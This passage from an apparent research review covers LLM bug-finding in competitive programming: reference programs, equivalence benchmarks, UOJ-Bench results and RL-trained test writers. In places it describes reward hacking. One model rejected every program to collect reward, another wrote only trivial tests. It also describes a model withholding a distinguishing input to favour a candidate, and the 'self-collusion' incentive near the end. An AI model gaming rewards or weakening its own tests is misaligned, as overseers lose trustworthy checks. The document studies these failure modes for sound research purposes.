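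Even with an imperfect reference, finding a difference is much stronger evidence than finding none. Wrong candidates are flagged 60% of the time and correct ones 5%, so a flag multiplies the odds that a candidate is wrong by 12. In the first set, the odds rise from 1:9 to 12:9, which is the 57% in the table. Wrong candidates go unflagged 40% of the time and correct ones 95%, so the absence of a flag divides the odds by only about 2.4.

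Improving the reference programs usually makes flags more trustworthy than finding a stronger attacker does. If the attack flagged 1% of correct candidates instead of 5%, flag precision in the first set would rise from 57% to 87%. Raising the exposure rate from 60% to 90% would increase precision only to 67%.

False flags of this kind also tend to cluster by task, because a faulty reference can cause most correct candidates for its task to be flagged without affecting other tasks. If nearly every candidate for one task fails on the same input, the tester should check the reference first.

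### Judging equivalence without running the programs

Another option is to have a model read two programs and classify them as equivalent or not. *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on this with 2,400 pairs of programs. Half the pairs were labelled "equivalent", so guessing would score 50%. The best model overall, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 82.3%, and it scored 96.5% when the equivalent programs differed only in their variable names. In the two hardest categories, the best score by any model was 63.8% for programs that run on graphics processors and 76.2% for C programs from which a tool had removed either useless or necessary code.

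The models tended to classify programs as equivalent if they looked alike and inequivalent if they looked different. This is a problem when looking for bugs, because a wrong candidate may differ from a correct program by a single character.

Some of the benchmark's labels were wrong too. EquiBench treated any two accepted contest submissions for the same problem as equivalent, so it took passing the tests as proof of equivalence. Kachroo and colleagues audited its 1,200 Python pairs and found, by running the programs, that 216 were mislabeled. All 216 were among the 400 pairs that had different algorithms and were labeled equivalent, so 54% of that group was wrong. In one pair, both programs are meant to add up the first n decimal digits of a fraction. For 10/3 and n = 16, the correct answer is 48, but one program prints 50 because it uses rounded decimal arithmetic, which turns the last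 3 into a 5.

The 54% is surprisingly high. If 4.4% of accepted programs were wrong, as in Xie and colleagues' audit, only about 9% of pairs would contain at least one wrong program. The two audits used different submissions, which may explain the gap, but some of the inputs may also have broken the tasks' constraints.

If the corrections are right, they change what the models' scores mean. On the 400 pairs that differed in algorithm but had no renamed variables, o4-mini's answers matched 89% of the labels and differed from the other 44. Execution contradicted 111 labels in that group. The model must have judged at least 67 non-equivalent pairs to be equivalent, and its true accuracy was between 61% and 83%.

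Newer models reason about code much better, but a correct verdict can still rest on a faulty argument. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) gave five recent models 200 pairs of programs in two small languages with unfamiliar symbols or reversed conditions. When asked for a verdict and an explanation in ordinary language, the models were right 90.6% of the time. But every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%, and the result does not measure how well the models notice differences.

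The models then had to write proofs in a format that software could check. The checker accepted 56.4% of first attempts and about 80% after the models received feedback on their errors. Results varied widely among the models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 94% of its first attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 54.5% to 97.5% with feedback. The checker examined loops only up to a limited number of repetitions, so an accepted proof covers less than a full mathematical proof would. When judging single steps, the models also accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the checker's solver had refuted.

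One of the pairs draws part of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, one pixel at a time. Opus 5.5 correctly called the two programs equivalent, but its explanation wrongly claimed that the variables x and y match at the start of every pass through the outer loop. One program resets them at the end of a pixel and the other at the start of the next. In a test run, x was 0 in one program and 5 in the other at the start of a pass. That run was enough to disprove the claim about x and y, but no number of test runs could have proved that the programs are equivalent.

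Models make similar mistakes with code from real projects. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked a model to predict whether two patches would give the same test results, without running the project's code. In one case, both patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year. The model concluded that both would print 76 for the year 476 because it assumed that "format" was Python's standard function. The project defined its own function with that name, and one patch would have crashed. A prompt that required evidence for each step raised accuracy on 170 difficult pairs from 78% to 89%. In about half of the remaining errors, the model missed a real difference.

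Models also predict differences that don't exist. When Kachroo and colleagues ran 109 patches that their system had classified as different from the developers' fix, 94 did behave differently, 14 did not, and one result was unclear. The 14 included changes to code that never runs and changes that other code compensated for.

Once execution has confirmed that two programs differ on an input, nobody needs to trust the reasoning that produced it. Anyone can rerun the programs and get the same result, even if the model found the input by luck or, as in ProbeGen's grid example, through a mistaken explanation. The tester still has to trust the reference, the validator and the checker, which is a good reason not to let the attacking model write them unsupervised. A model's report that it found no difference is only as reliable as its search. A careless model can miss a distinguishing input, and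 a model that favours a candidate can withhold one. Neither can make a correct candidate fail a valid test unless the reference or the checking system is faulty.

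## Controlled experiments on programs known to be wrong

The most direct way to measure an exposure rate is to collect programs known to be wrong, ask a model to find a valid input on which each one fails, and count the successes. Such an input exists for every program in the set, so an unsuccessful attempt is always a miss. But a set with no correct programs can't be used to measure false rejections, and the exposure rate depends heavily on which wrong programs the researchers chose.

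One of these experiments also tested whether a model attacks better when it can read the reference as well as the candidate.

### REFUTE: the same attack with and without the reference

REFUTE is the benchmark of 324 wrong Codeforces submissions that Sinha and colleagues published in February 2025. The main runs used arrangement (a), in which the model wrote a program meant to print a failing input. One variant used arrangement (b), which added the problem author's correct solution to the prompt. The five models tested were among the best of their time but are now well out of date.

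Sinha and colleagues tried several set-ups without the reference. One used a plain prompt, another added three worked examples, and two let the model run code. The plain prompt is the right baseline because the variant with the reference uses almost the same wording and adds the correct code. The first two columns of results in the table below compare these two prompts. The last two are for random search, a different method.

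| Model | Plain prompt | Plain prompt with reference | Random search, model's own solution | Random search, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 8.6% | 9.3% | 8.3% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.8% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6% | 2.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 7.7% |

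Three models did slightly better with the reference in the prompt, and two did worse. The absolute differences are tiny. For o3-mini, 0.7 points is about two programs, 30 instead of 28. Across all five models, there were about 73 successes without the reference and 72 with it, out of 1,620 attempts each. A rate of 9% measured on 324 programs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest gain or loss for any one model. It does make a large average benefit for these models unlikely.

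With the reference solution, o3-mini broke a partly different set of programs than with the plain prompt. About ten of its 30 successes with the reference were on programs it had not broken with any other prompt or with the code-running agents. At most about 20 of the 30 can therefore overlap with its 28 successes from the plain prompt, so with the reference it failed on at least about eight of those 28 programs. The reference may not have caused these changes, because running the plain prompt twice might produce similar ones. Sinha and colleagues don't report such a repeat.

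The results were very different for random search, in which the model writes a generator of random inputs and a computer runs it for a minute or two. The search looks for an input on which the candidate and a second program disagree. In one version, the model wrote the second program itself, usually as a slow solution that tries every possibility. In the other, the model read the reference, and the search used it as the second program. DeepSeek-V3 broke 4.0% of the programs with its own solutions and 15.1% with the reference, the highest rate for any model and method in the study.

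Much of this gain probably came from running the reference rather than reading it. When the models wrote their own solutions, about 35% of searches ended with an input that didn't break the candidate. In 86% of those cases the model's slow solution was wrong, so the search had stopped at a false alarm. Slow solutions also limit the search to small inputs, while the reference can run on full-size ones, which may expose a number that overflows or an array that is too short. The experiment can't separate the effects of reading and running the reference because it changed both what the model read and what the computer ran. But the same models gained almost nothing on average from reading the reference alone.

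### How the choice of programs changes the rate

REFUTE's rates are low partly by design. Sinha and colleagues dropped the easiest problems and took one wrong submission for each of the others. They preferred submissions that had passed all the original tests before another user hacked them, then those that had passed many tests before failing. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking then wrote a random test generator for each problem from the statement alone, and they removed the 58 of the remaining 403 submissions whose bugs the generator exposed within a minute.

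If REFUTE had included the 58 programs that random testing broke, and o3-mini had broken them all, o3-mini's success rate would have been 86 out of 382, or 22.5%, instead of 8.6%. REFUTE therefore measures how well models find bugs that random testing misses. This is sensible, because nobody needs an expensive model to find the other bugs, but it doesn't show how often a model can break a typical wrong program.

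TestCase-Eval, from *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to that. It uses 500 Codeforces problems from 2024, with 20 wrong submissions for each, sampled to keep the usual mix of error types and difficulty. In the "fault exposure" task, which uses arrangement (a), the model had to write out one small input in full rather than submit a generator. The best of 19 models, Qwen3-32B, broke 43.8% of the programs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs broke 41.6%, although the much larger R1 broke only 5.8% of the programs in REFUTE. Most of that gap must come from the choice of programs.

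The ban on generators made some bugs hard to expose. Qwen3-32B found failing inputs for 52% of the programs that give wrong answers but only 21% of those that run out of time, probably because a short input rarely makes a program slow. But 439 of the 500 problems let one input contain many separate cases, so a model could try several ideas in a single answer.

Yang and colleagues also asked two experienced Codeforces users to do the task for 20 of the problems. The users broke 93.3% of the programs on average, more than twice the best model's rate.

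In a second TestCase-Eval task, the model reads only the problem statement and writes inputs meant to catch as many wrong programs as possible. A single input from Qwen3-32B caught 50.8% of them, more than when the model could read the candidate program. Of the 19 models, 16 had a higher rate without the candidate's code than with it, whereas the two experts rose from 56.2% without the code to 93.3% with it. The tasks used different samples of programs, and Yang and colleagues don't draw this comparison, so small differences mean little. Still, reading the candidate apparently helped the experts a great deal and the models little or not at all. If models from early 2025 couldn't make good use of the candidate's code, it is less surprising that REFUTE found no benefit from giving them a second program to read.

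The models may not have understood the tasks. TCGBench, introduced in *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reduces that risk by including only problems that OpenAI's o1-mini solved at the first attempt. It contains 208 problems, each with five wrong programs that passed at least 60% of the official tests. Under arrangement (a), the model wrote a "targeted generator" to break each program. Most models succeeded less than 60% of the time on the first attempt. Six student volunteers, who each had at least three years of contest experience and 15 minutes per program, did clearly better.

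Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a correct program ran normally on the input and the wrong program crashed, ran out of time or gave a different output. This criterion does not include a separate check that the input was valid, so some successes may not be real. Even so, it seems a model can solve a task and still fail to find an input that exposes a wrong solution to it.

### UOJ-Bench

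Models have become much better at this since 2025. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) introduced UOJ-Bench, which uses programs from the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese contest site where users can hack each other's accepted programs. The easy split has 479 submissions that the site's standard tests caught. The hard split has 1,046 that passed those tests and failed only when another user found a hack.

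Under arrangement (a), the model writes a Python generator, and the site's own validator, reference and checker decide whether the attack works. UOJ-Bench includes programs that crash or run out of time, as well as problems with several right outputs, all of which REFUTE left out. These are the results for a single attempt without tools:

| Model | Easy split | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61% | 44% |
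| GPT-5 | 52% | 38% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 9% |

Claude Opus 4.5's low score probably reflects how it was set up. On the hard split it wrote about 1,600 tokens per answer, compared with Gemini's 21,000 or so, so it can't have reasoned at much length. In Xu and colleagues' main results, every model broke fewer than half of the programs in the hard split. A supplementary analysis adds GPT-5.2, which broke 59% of the programs for ordinary problems and 54% of those for problems that need a special checker.

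Gemini exposed bugs in 56% of the programs that crash and 48% of those that give a wrong answer, but only 35% of those that run out of time. It also did worse on problems with a special checker, where an output can differ from the reference solution's and still be correct. Its rate on those problems was 28%, compared with 46% on the rest.

Sinha and colleagues concluded from REFUTE that breaking a wrong program can be harder for a model than solving the problem. They estimated from o3-mini's contest rating that it could solve 49% of the problems, yet it broke only 9% of the programs. In UOJ-Bench, the reverse was true on the hardest group of problems, where Gemini wrote a correct solution only 19% of the time but broke 31% of the wrong programs. The gap in REFUTE therefore seems to have depended on the models and on how the programs were selected.

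#### Repeated attempts and their cost

Xu and colleagues also gave Gemini up to 100 independent attempts at each of 100 programs from the hard split, and it exposed bugs in 93 of them. For the other seven, the chance of success on a single attempt must have been far below the 44% average.

One of the seven programs shows why. It simplifies a graph by merging edges, and each merged edge stores two numbers that the program later divides. It does all its arithmetic modulo the prime 998,244,353 and never checks whether a divisor is zero. To expose the bug, an attacker must build a graph where contributions from many edges add up to a multiple of that prime. A UOJ user had built one, but a random graph is very unlikely to work. A model can understand the flaw without being able to construct such a graph.

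Showing GPT-OSS-120B the result of each failed attack didn't help much. Over ten turns with this feedback, it did about as well as it did in ten separate attempts. This result comes from only one model, and the feedback contained little more than the model's own input and the candidate's output.

At the prices Xu and colleagues list, one attempt by Gemini cost about 26 cents, so 100 attempts on a hard-to-break program cost about $26. GPT-OSS-120B broke more programs for the same money because it could make thousands of cheap attempts. Even so, Xu and colleagues estimate that scaling it up far enough costs about $1 per submission. UOJ receives roughly 100,000 submissions a year, and its ordinary tests cost less than $500 a year to run.

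#### Full-score submissions

Xu and colleagues also used this method to look for bugs that nobody had found yet. They collected 5,060 submissions that still had full marks, taking more from problems with many past hacks. With repeated attempts, GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 10% of them. The results varied greatly by problem. It broke more than 5% of the full-score submissions on about 30 problems, and more than 10% on about 20.

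Those figures are higher than they would be across a whole site, because the sample favours problems with weak tests. Xu and colleagues therefore also took a random sample of 4,854 accepted submissions. Ten attempts per submission broke 200 of these (4.1%), compared with 5.3% of the first sample. The 4.1% is close to the 4.4% that Xie and colleagues confirmed on AtCoder with a different method, and both are lower bounds.

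Since these programs were not already known to be wrong, a faulty reference could have produced false successes. To guard against this, UOJ reruns every accepted solution to a problem on the new test whenever a hack works. If the official solution fails too, usually along with most of the others, an administrator investigates. If only a few programs fail, the site treats the bug as real. After Xu and colleagues submitted some of the hacks to the live site, several students received the automatic notice and fixed their programs.

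### A trained judge on the same programs

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues repeated the UOJ-Bench attacks with newer models on their own copy of the judging system. GPT-OSS-120B broke 20% of the programs in the hard split in both studies, so the two sets of results seem comparable. They also trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to judge programs and called the result Arbiter. All these attacks use arrangement (a).

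| Model | Tools | Easy split | Hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 79% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 77% | 67% |
| GLM-5.2 | None | 65% | 57% |
| Arbiter | Sandbox | 61% | 51% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Sandbox | 41% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 17% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 broke 77% of the programs in the hard split with one answer and no tools, although all of them had passed the site's standard tests. Its task was also harder than in the original study, where Xu and colleagues told the model that the code was buggy. Deng and colleagues asked the model to decide first whether each program was correct, and it didn't try to break the ones it accepted.

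This design distinguishes programs that a model never attacked from attacks that failed. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted a generator for 75% of the programs in the hard split. Nearly all the resulting inputs were valid, and 90% of the valid ones broke the candidate. About three quarters of its misses were therefore programs it never attacked, nearly always because it had judged them correct. GPT-5.5 attacked 89% of the programs, and its misses were split about evenly between the two kinds. Most misses by the untrained Qwen model without tools were failed attacks. It attacked 88% of the programs, but only 16% of its valid inputs broke the candidate.

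#### What training changed

Deng and colleagues first tried rewarding the model only for a correct verdict. This failed because 85% of the training programs were wrong, so the model could earn most of the reward by rejecting everything. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one per program, and its verdicts on new programs didn't improve. In the final version, a correct rejection alone earned 0.05 out of a possible 1, and an input that broke the program earned a further 0.75. Arbiter attacked more of the wrong programs than the original model had, and a larger share of its attacks worked.

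Training also lowers the cost of attacks. At the listed price, Arbiter's output cost $0.0045 per program on average, compared with about $0.29 for GPT-5.5 and $1.13 for Claude Opus 4.8. Checking each of the 100,000 submissions UOJ receives a year once with Arbiter would therefore cost about $450, roughly the same as running the site's ordinary tests. This estimate excludes the cost of processing the prompts and running the sandbox. Even so, cost is now mainly an objection to using the largest models or making thousands of repeated attempts.

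#### Adding correct programs

UOJ-Bench can't measure how a model judges correct programs, so Deng and colleagues built a second benchmark, USACO-Judge, from USA Computing Olympiad problems, with 300 accepted programs and 600 that had failed. Arbiter exposed bugs in 97% of the wrong programs for the easier problems and 79% for the harder ones. But on the harder problems it also wrongly rejected 33% of the correct programs, compared with about a fifth for GPT-5.5.

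These false bug reports come from the models' verdicts, and running the programs would catch them. Three competitive programmers audited 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses and found 37 that reported a bug in a program with full marks but included no working input as evidence.

Arbiter sometimes correctly found bugs in programs that had passed the official tests. One such program had to build a list of numbers that satisfied several conditions, such as a minimum value for part of the list. It stored each minimum in an array and used 0 to mean "no minimum recorded", but 0 was also a permitted minimum. Arbiter identified the conflict and wrote a 14-byte input that called for a one-number list whose minimum had to be 0. The program reported that no solution existed, although [0] is a valid solution.

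### Does reading the reference help?

None of the newer benchmarks repeats REFUTE's comparison between showing the model the reference solution and withholding it. TestCase-Eval, TCGBench, UOJ-Bench and the Arbiter experiments all withhold the reference while the model looks for a bug-exposing test, and *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) always shows it. These studies therefore don't measure how much seeing the reference helps current models, and the best available evidence comes from examining why it didn't help in REFUTE.

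The Program Semantic Inequivalence Game uses arrangement (b). One model, Alice, receives a short Python program and writes an altered version, along with an input on which the two programs behave differently. If a computer confirms the difference, a second model, Bob, reads both programs and tries to find such an input. Alice wins if Bob fails. The original program serves as the reference because any departure from its behaviour counts as a difference.

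Miceli Barone and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for both players. They trained Alice for seven rounds to produce pairs that an untrained Bob would find difficult, but the untrained Bob still solved 76% of the pairs based on Alice's training programs and 88% of those based on new programs. After one round of training, Bob solved 87% and 92%, respectively. In an earlier experiment with another model, the checking code mistakenly tested whether two outputs were the same object in memory instead of whether they had the same value. It therefore accepted some differences that didn't exist, and Miceli Barone and colleagues withdrew the gain they had first reported.

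These rates are far higher than any in REFUTE, though the programs are much simpler. Even a weak model can compare two programs and find an input on which their outputs differ, at least when the programs are short and one is an edited copy of the other. REFUTE's result therefore needs a more specific explanation than a general inability to compare code.

#### Too much code to compare

Prompt length alone is a weak explanation, although a model given the reference may lose track of the details, and following two programs by hand is more work than following one. The programs in REFUTE are short. The median problem statement has 1,018 characters, the median candidate 1,962 and the median reference 1,552, so the reference makes a typical prompt about 50% longer, which is not unusual for these models. Sinha and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the candidate's length and the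 success of the two best models.

#### Two different algorithms

The references in REFUTE are the problem authors' own solutions, which may solve the problem differently from the candidate. In the largest-sum task, a contestant might split the list in half, solve each half, and then look for a better run across the middle. That program would differ from the simple reference on almost every line, and few of the differences would be related to a bug. The reference would still show the model the right answer for any input, but the model could also work that out from the problem statement.

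The Inequivalence Game results are consistent with this explanation, since the game's programs come in closely matched pairs, but they aren't strong evidence because its programs are also easier. UOJ-Bench could support a better test. Its repair task has 216 wrong programs from the same source as the hard split, each paired with a later version by the same author that passes every test and is at least 95% identical to the wrong one. If showing the model the author's fix helped much more than showing it the official solution, the difference in algorithms would be the likely cause.

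#### Constructing the input

Several results suggest that a model can identify what is wrong with a program and still be unable to build an input that triggers the bug. A reference solution wouldn't help much with building that input.

For 66 of the wrong programs in TCGBench, people wrote an explanation of the error and instructions for building an input that exposes it. One program, which was supposed to count how often each of several words occurs in a text, set up its search table incorrectly. The instructions were to use short words that are also the beginnings or endings of longer ones, and to repeat them so that they overlap in the text. When Cao and colleagues added such notes to the prompt, three models succeeded much more often on the first attempt. But even with ten attempts, the models didn't expose the bug in every program, so finding the bug was only part of the difficulty.

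Of the 216 programs in UOJ-Bench's harder repair task, Gemini repaired 42 that it couldn't break (find an input on which the program fails) in a single attempt, and broke 37 that it couldn't repair. A correct repair is in effect the model's own reference solution, and it differs from the candidate by only a few lines, but in those 42 cases that wasn't enough for Gemini to produce a distinguishing input. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the repairs came from habit. A model may change `(a - b) % m` to `(a - b + m) % m` because it has often seen that correction, without working out that the bug appears only when `a` is less than `b`.

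In Deng and colleagues' audit, too, Arbiter sometimes diagnosed a program correctly without producing an input that made it fail. When a correct diagnosis came with an input, the input worked 72% of the time. The rate was only 10% when the diagnosis was wrong or too vague to be useful, so understanding the bug does matter.

#### What a good solution is worth

A result from UOJ-Bench seems to suggest the opposite. On its hard split, Gemini broke 60% of the programs for problems it could solve and 30% of those for problems it couldn't. Problems that are easier to solve are probably also easier to attack, which would produce this pattern even if knowing a correct solution didn't help. If knowing a solution did cause the difference, showing the model the reference should close much of the gap. REFUTE controlled what the model saw and found no effect of that size, though its models were weaker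 and its programs were harder to break.

Difficulty in constructing the input is the best-supported explanation for the 2025 models, and the difference in algorithms is plausible but untested. Both explanations may fail for newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely failed when it tried to break a program. Most of its misses were wrong programs that it accepted as correct, and it might well have rejected them if it had a correct program for comparison. If so, the reference would help current models more than it helped those in REFUTE.

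To settle this, a researcher could run the same model with the same prompt on the 1,046 programs in UOJ-Bench's hard split, with and without the reference. A third condition could let the model execute the reference without reading its code, which would separate the two effects that REFUTE's random search combined. Each condition should run more than once, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for an effect. With that many programs, a change of five or six points would probably be visible.

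## Training a model to attack, with the reference as judge

A reference program can also help train the model that writes the tests. It scores thousands of attempted tests, and rewarding the model for the good ones gradually teaches it to write more of them. Most of the systems below train a model to write a complete test, with both an input and an expected output. They need the reference only during training, so afterwards the model must work out the right output itself.

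### Soundness and discrimination

Suppose the model proposes an input x and an expected output y. The reference returns R(x) and the candidate returns C(x). A good test meets two conditions:

- **Soundness:** R(x) = y, so the test agrees with the reference.
- **Discrimination:** C(x) ≠ y, so the candidate fails the test.

The simplest reward is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Here are three possible tests for the largest-sum candidate that never returns a negative number:

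| Input | Expected output | Sound? | Candidate fails? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, -2, 5] | 7 | Yes | No | 0 |
| [-3, -1, -2] | -3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| [-3, -1, -2] | -1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The middle row shows why rewarding discrimination alone isn't enough. If the reward didn't depend on soundness, the model could write any wrong expected output, and every correct program would fail the test.

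All the test-writing systems below learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward r becomes an "advantage":

(r - average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 tests get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, those 4 each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other 12 each have about -0.6. If no test gets a reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is a serious problem for a weak model, which rarely writes a test that is both sound and discriminating.

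### Soundness first, then attacks

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, from September 2026, splits the reward to solve this problem. Its method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), trains one model to write both programs and tests. Depending on the prompt, the model either writes a program or is shown one it wrote recently and has to write a test that exposes a bug in it.

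In stage one, the reward is 1 if a test is sound and isn't a copy of an example in the task statement. This stage ends when about 75% of the tests are sound, which took 200 training steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 for one with 7 billion.

In stage two, the test must also make the program in the prompt fail. A crash or timeout counts as a failure. TCS now stores only programs that run but fail at least one of the dataset's own tests. It discards old programs so that the model keeps attacking the mistakes it currently makes. When the smaller model trained on the stage-two reward from the start, its reward stayed near zero for a long time.

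One task gives some of the scores during a football match, in order, and asks for the largest possible number of moments when the score was level. The trained model proposed a match with the known scores 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3. The right answer is 4, because the score could have been level at 0:0, 1:1, 2:2 and 3:3. The candidate printed 5 because it counted 2:2 twice, at the end of one interval and again at the start of the next.

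The reward does not include a validator, so the model can also earn it with an invalid input. Suppose a largest-sum program starts its best sum at -1,001. The program is correct on every valid list, because the task allows no number below -1,000. A model that had learned to use numbers outside the allowed range might test the program with [-5000] and wrongly reject it.

### A bound on choosing a wrong program

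After training, TCS uses its tests to choose among N programs for a new task. The model writes M tests for each program, which makes K = N × M tests in total. Every program runs on all of them, and TCS picks the one that passes the most. The paper proves that

P(TCS picks a wrong program) ≤ (N - 1) × exp(-K(δ - α)² / 2)

where exp is the exponential function and the two Greek letters describe a random test from the pool:

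- α is the probability that the test is unsound.
- δ is the probability that the test is sound and a given wrong program fails it. This probability differs between wrong programs, and δ is the lowest value among them.

The proof compares a right program with one wrong program. A sound test that breaks the wrong program adds a point to the right program's lead, and only an unsound test can reduce that lead. After K tests, the right program's expected lead is at least K(δ - α). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded numbers, the chance that the actual lead is zero or less is at most exp(-K(δ - α)² / 2). Adding up this chance over the wrong programs, of which there are at most N - 1, gives the bound.

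The proof assumes that the reference and at least one of the N programs are correct, that the tests are independent, that all inputs are valid, and that δ is greater than α.

With 16 programs, bringing the bound below 5% takes 72 tests if δ - α is 0.4 and 286 if it is 0.2. In the main experiment on TACO, a dataset of contest problems, TCS used 16 programs and 16 tests, one for each program. With so few tests, the bound is above 100%, and therefore uninformative, unless δ - α is at least 0.58. The real difference was probably much smaller. If a program has a subtle bug that only its own test exposes, δ can't exceed 1/16, or about 6%.

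The bound is still a useful guide to what training should improve. Stage one lowers α and stage two raises δ. The bound also suggests that more tests should help, and using four tests per program instead of one did raise the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TACO slightly, from 35.4% to 36.4%.

### What the two stages achieved

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* does not report an exposure rate for its tests. It measures how often the chosen program is right. These are the TACO results for the 7-billion-parameter model, without help from any of the dataset's tests:

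| Training | One program, no selection | Best of 16 by the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 18.7% |
| Imitation of a larger model's programs and tests | 18.9% | 27.3% |
| TCS | 24.1% | 35.4% |

TCS improved both the programs and the tests, so the right-hand column combines two gains. An experiment with the smaller model separates them, and its results suggest that learning to write correct programs doesn't teach a model to test them. Using the model's own tests to select programs added only 0.8 points to its accuracy after reinforcement learning on programs alone, compared with 7.5 points after reinforcement learning on tests alone and 8.2 after TCS.

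The second stage improved results moderately. With one dataset test as an extra filter, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 39.4% after both stages and 36.7% after the same amount of training on soundness alone.

Unreliable tests can lower accuracy. Selecting among the TCS model's programs with tests from CodeRM-8B, a test writer trained only by imitation, gave 23.7% accuracy, slightly worse than using a single program without selection.

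### Four other designs

ATGen, UTRL, Code-A1 and HarnessLLM use the same basic reward but differ in what the test writer sees and who supplies the expected output.

| System | Test writer sees the candidate? | Expected output during training | Exposure of bugs | Code-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | Yes | Model predicts it, reference confirms it | Not reported | 14.4% to 24.1% on TACO |
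| ATGen | Yes | Model predicts it, reference confirms it | 14.4% to 37.0% | Improves when a separate model trains on ATGen's tests |
| UTRL | No | Model predicts it, reference filters out bad tests | Measured through selection: 9.8% to 14.9% | 15.3% on TACO, against 15.9% with the dataset's tests |
| Code-A1 | Yes | Model predicts it, reference corrects it | Share of planted bugs caught: 51.3% to 53.1% | 68.4% to 70.7% on average |
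| HarnessLLM | Yes | Model writes a program that checks the output; reference must pass | 25.3% to 37.9% | Not trained |

The rows use different models and programs, so they don't rank the systems.

#### ATGen

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write tests for buggy programs written by GPT-4o-mini. A test counts as a success only if its expected output is right and the program fails it. Once the model can break a program, *ATGEN* replaces that program with a harder one, sampling new programs from GPT-4o-mini until one passes the model's test but fails the dataset's tests.

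Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Training raised the success rate from 14.4% to 34.0% with a fixed set of programs and to 37.0% with the replacements. On the hardest third of the bugs, the trained model reached 21.1%, barely above the 20.1% that GPT-4-turbo reached without special training.

Li and colleagues also tried different rewards and measured how often the input alone was good enough, with the reference supplying the output:

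| Reward | Right expected output | Input exposes the bug | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid separately for a right output and a bug-exposing input | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Paid only when both conditions hold | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |

If the tester has no reference, the two rewards work about equally well. In a solution attack, the reference supplies the output, and rewarding the input separately exposes many more bugs. The inputs that expose bugs are often unusual ones whose output is hard to predict, so a model that must predict the output learns to choose easier inputs. Most of these systems therefore train the model for a somewhat different task from a solution attack.

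#### UTRL

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train two separate models in turn, a test writer and a code writer. The test writer writes a whole test suite from the task statement alone. Unsound tests are removed using the reference, and the discrimination reward is the share of eight sampled programs that fail at least one remaining test. The code writer is then trained to pass the tests.

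The soundness part of the reward is

number of sound tests / max(number of tests, 12)

Because the formula divides by at least 12, a suite with one trivial test scores only 1/12. Dividing by the actual number of tests would give that suite 1/1, and in a trial of that version the model ended up writing only a few trivial tests. The total reward weights soundness at 0.15 and discrimination at 0.85. Without the soundness part, more than half the tests were unsound.

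To measure test quality, Lee and colleagues used the tests to choose the best of 32 programs written by another model. The 4-billion-parameter model's tests led to a correct program 9.8% of the time before training and 14.9% after. The dataset's own tests reached 20.3%, so the generated suites still missed many bugs.

After the code writer's training in this competition, the share of its programs that the tests caught fell from 62.6% to 37.5%. Further training of the test writer raised this to 44.7%, but a third round brought no notable improvement.

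#### HarnessLLM

In *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the model writes input generators and a checker instead of predicting outputs one at a time. For a task much like the largest-sum one, it generated random lists of negative numbers and required the output to equal the largest number in the list. The same checker works for any number of such lists. When a model predicts each output separately, every extra test adds another chance of a mistake. If each output is right 90% of the time, all the outputs in a set of 20 are right only 12% of the time.

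The reward is 1 if the reference passes and the candidate fails. It is 0.1 if some input makes the two programs differ but the checker is too strict or too loose. It is 0 if no input makes them differ or if an input crashes the reference.

Liu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate successful examples, so the starting rate in the table already includes that step. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate of correctly exposed bugs from 25.3% to 37.9% on Codeforces programs written by a model not used in training. A version that predicted outputs reached 32.4%. The reference solution failed 26.8% of the trained model's test programs, which is a high rate of false alarms for anyone without a reference to catch them.

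### One model or two?

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, argue that a model shouldn't write tests for its own programs when it can see them. It would benefit from writing weak tests, because its reward for code that passes would make up for its lower reward for testing. They call this "self-collusion".

Their reward formulas show how this could happen. Let p be the share of new tests that a program passes, and suppose all the tests are sound. At the start of training, the program earns p. The tests earn 0.5 for soundness and 0.5(1 - p) for discrimination. The total is

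p + 0.5 + 0.5(1 - p) = 1 + p/2

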